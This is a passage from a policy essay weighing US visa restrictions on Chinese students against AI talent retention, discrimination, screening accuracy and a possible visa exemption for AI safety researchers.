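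The Select Committee disputes that Chinese graduate students bring in much money. At one university, Chinese nationals made up over 20% of doctoral students but provided only 0.2% of the tuition income from doctoral programmes. This is a fair point about doctorates, which universities usually fund. But in the committee's figures from another university, 1,115 of 2,580 Chinese graduate students relied mainly on assistantships, so most were funded mainly in other ways. Losing master's students and undergraduates would therefore hurt university budgets much more than losing doctoral students, though doctoral students matter more for AI research.

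### The talent America would lose

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment makes the best-documented case that America needs Chinese AI researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers had stayed in the country, and they call for more investment in American high schools, more research grants and more certainty about visas. The Institute for Progress opposes the proposed fee on OPT for similar reasons, and Cato has long favoured more immigration of every kind.

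Nine Democrats on the House Select Committee also oppose blanket visa revocations. In a May 2025 statement, *Krishnamoorthi, Eight Select Committee Democrats Condemn Visa Revocations Targeting Chinese Students*, they wrote, "We should be pushing for these students to stay here in America". They also called for a targeted government response to real threats. One of the nine, Seth Moulton, told reporters that STEM fields carry real security risks, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Fear Brain Drain as the Trump Administration Targets Foreign Students*.

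The parties are closer than their rhetoric suggests, since most Democrats who have spoken on the issue accept screening and few Republicans have endorsed a ban. They divide more sharply over rules for foreign students in general. In early December 2026 the Senate voted 52–46 against taking up a resolution that would have stopped DHS from bringing back fixed-length stays, according to IANS's *US Senate rejects bid to permanently bar fixed-stay rule for international students* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump's four-year student visa cap faces fresh challenge* (2026) reports that Republicans blocked the measure, proposed by Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin.

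The best reply to the talent argument is that even if most researchers stay, a few of those who leave may be very valuable. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from a think tank that promotes American technology, calls the movement of talent legitimate and even beneficial but argues that China exploits it through an organised espionage system. That risk is a good reason to watch particular people and programmes, but it does not outweigh the benefit of the many researchers who settle in America.

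### Discrimination and fear

Chinese-American groups argue that suspicion of Chinese students spreads to anyone with a Chinese name. The Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, published *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), which describes the prosecutions as a window into a "new Red Scare". A survey by Xie and colleagues suggests that many Chinese-origin scientists at American universities feel unsafe.

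Discrimination may also undermine the aim of the restrictions. In the 2024 survey of Chinese graduate students, 60% reported discrimination on campus, and those students were 4.6 times more likely to plan to return to China, according to Migration Information Source. The survey can't show that discrimination caused their plans, since students who already want to leave may be more likely to notice it. Only 21% of those planning to return gave discrimination as a reason, about half the share who cited family.

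Defenders of the rules can answer that they depend on citizenship, not race. CSIS supports that distinction. It found that nationality helps predict espionage while ethnicity does not, and that Chinese agents very rarely recruit Americans of Chinese descent. The distinction holds in principle but has often failed in practice. For example, Gang Chen, an MIT professor whom prosecutors charged before dropping the case, was an American citizen.

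### Positions that fit neither camp

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, writing for the Hoover Institution, worry about losing talent but do not think openness alone will solve the problem. They write that American institutions train researchers who then leave, and that China now produces leading AI researchers who never come to America. Better retention would help only with the first problem, and visa restrictions cannot solve the second.

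Trump's statements about Chinese students have changed more than his policy. In August 2018 he reportedly said that "almost every student" from China was a spy, a remark quoted at the start of the law review article *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*. He signed Proclamation 10043 in 2020. As a candidate in June 2024, he said that foreign graduates of American colleges should automatically get green cards. In August 2025 he defended admitting 600,000 Chinese students and said that "we're going to get along with China" (The Washington Times, 2025). He has still kept the proclamation throughout his second term.

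Leaders of AI companies have talked far more about chips than about Chinese students. When the H-1B fee was announced, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told CNBC that America should attract the brightest people, and also welcomed what Trump was doing. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in the same interview that the country needed the smartest people and that financial incentives seemed reasonable. Neither was talking about Chinese students in particular. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is a prominent supporter of limits on selling chips to China, but that does not show where he stands on visas, since someone could want both to keep chips from Chinese companies and to bring Chinese researchers to California.

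### Does anyone weigh the spread of safety methods?

The possibility that Americans might be safer if Chinese developers knew more about testing and controlling their models seems to be rarely discussed. It does not appear in Proclamation 10043, the Select Committee's report on student visas, Fishman's case for a ban, the House Democrats' statement, or the articles by Feinberg and by Sheehan and Zhuang. All of them treat knowledge as something that helps whichever country has it.

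The Select Committee lists artificial intelligence, alongside hypersonics and nuclear engineering, as a field that needs closer scrutiny. A student learning to detect deception in models would therefore face the same checks as one learning to make models more capable.

In studying cooperation on AI safety, Jeffrey Ding, RAND, and Bucknall and colleagues all consider what rivals should share, but mostly as a matter for governments or joint research projects. The closest thing to a position on travel may be a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called for visiting-researcher programmes to speed up work on AI safety. Such visitors would normally need J-1 visas to enter the United States, but the statement did not mention American visa rules.

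No prominent AI safety organisation or Chinese expert seems to have argued publicly that visa restrictions keep safety methods from China, or that they should do so. Someone may have raised it in private, since many US–China dialogues publish little of what participants say. The lack of public argument is not evidence that people considered the question and dismissed it, because safety organisations may have put their effort into chips and regulation, which affect many more AI systems than the visas of a few hundred researchers.

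### Narrower rules

Democrats, Nowrasteh and some supporters of restriction all favour screening students individually, but rare threats are hard to screen for. Suppose 63 of the 254,458 Chinese students were spies, and a test caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would catch about 57 spies and flag about 2,540 innocent students, or roughly 45 for every spy caught. Real vetting is unlikely to be that accurate, and no interview can identify a student whom Chinese officials will first approach two years later.

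Screening works better when it is based on facts that officials can check, such as a job at a military laboratory or a scholarship that obliges the student to return. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2020) describes Chinese government scholarships of this kind. Fishman relies heavily on the Commission's report, but the Commission assumes that such programmes target a minority of Chinese students and that most Chinese students contribute positively to American research.

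Restrictions could depend on a student's project instead of their university. A Harbin graduate could then study machine translation in Illinois but not work on drone guidance. American export law already does something similar, since showing controlled technology to a foreign student can require a licence. Most university research is exempt because researchers intend to publish it, but the Select Committee thinks that exemption is too generous. The committee would bar people with ties to blacklisted organisations from federally funded projects, and all Chinese nationals from laboratories that the government supports.

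Universities might struggle to enforce rules that restrict students by research project. The University of Maryland told the House Select Committee on China that it does not comprehensively track what its students research. Doctoral students also change projects, share offices and help each other with code, and the same AI method may be useful for both translation and drones. Such rules would also not cover other channels, such as co-authorship with researchers in China, who need no American visa. The committee's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) identifies more than 1,400 publications from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners.

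**Easier green cards for graduates** would build on America's main advantage, that most Chinese doctoral graduates want to stay, and would protect them from the H-1B lottery and fees. But Congress would have to change the law, which caps employment-based green cards and generally limits each country to about 7% of the total, so Chinese applicants often wait for years. In 2022 the House passed a bill that would have exempted people with STEM doctorates from the caps, but the final law left out the exemption. A green card also can't stop researchers from going home or Chinese officials from threatening their parents.

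The government could try exempting safety research without a new law. The Secretaries of State and Homeland Security already decide which fields Proclamation 10043 exempts, and they could add a short list of safety topics, such as testing models for deception. If a court revived the original H-1B payment, the Secretary of Homeland Security could also use its national-interest exception for safety researchers hired from abroad.

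The exemption would be hard to define. Applicants would have a reason to describe ordinary AI work as safety research, and a consular officer could not easily tell the difference. Some alignment methods also make models more useful, including for military purposes. An exemption for short visits to work on testing would be easier to enforce than one for a five-year doctorate, because the host could name the project and the people involved. But those visitors would come on J-1 visas, and Feinberg considers J-1 holders the greatest espionage risk.
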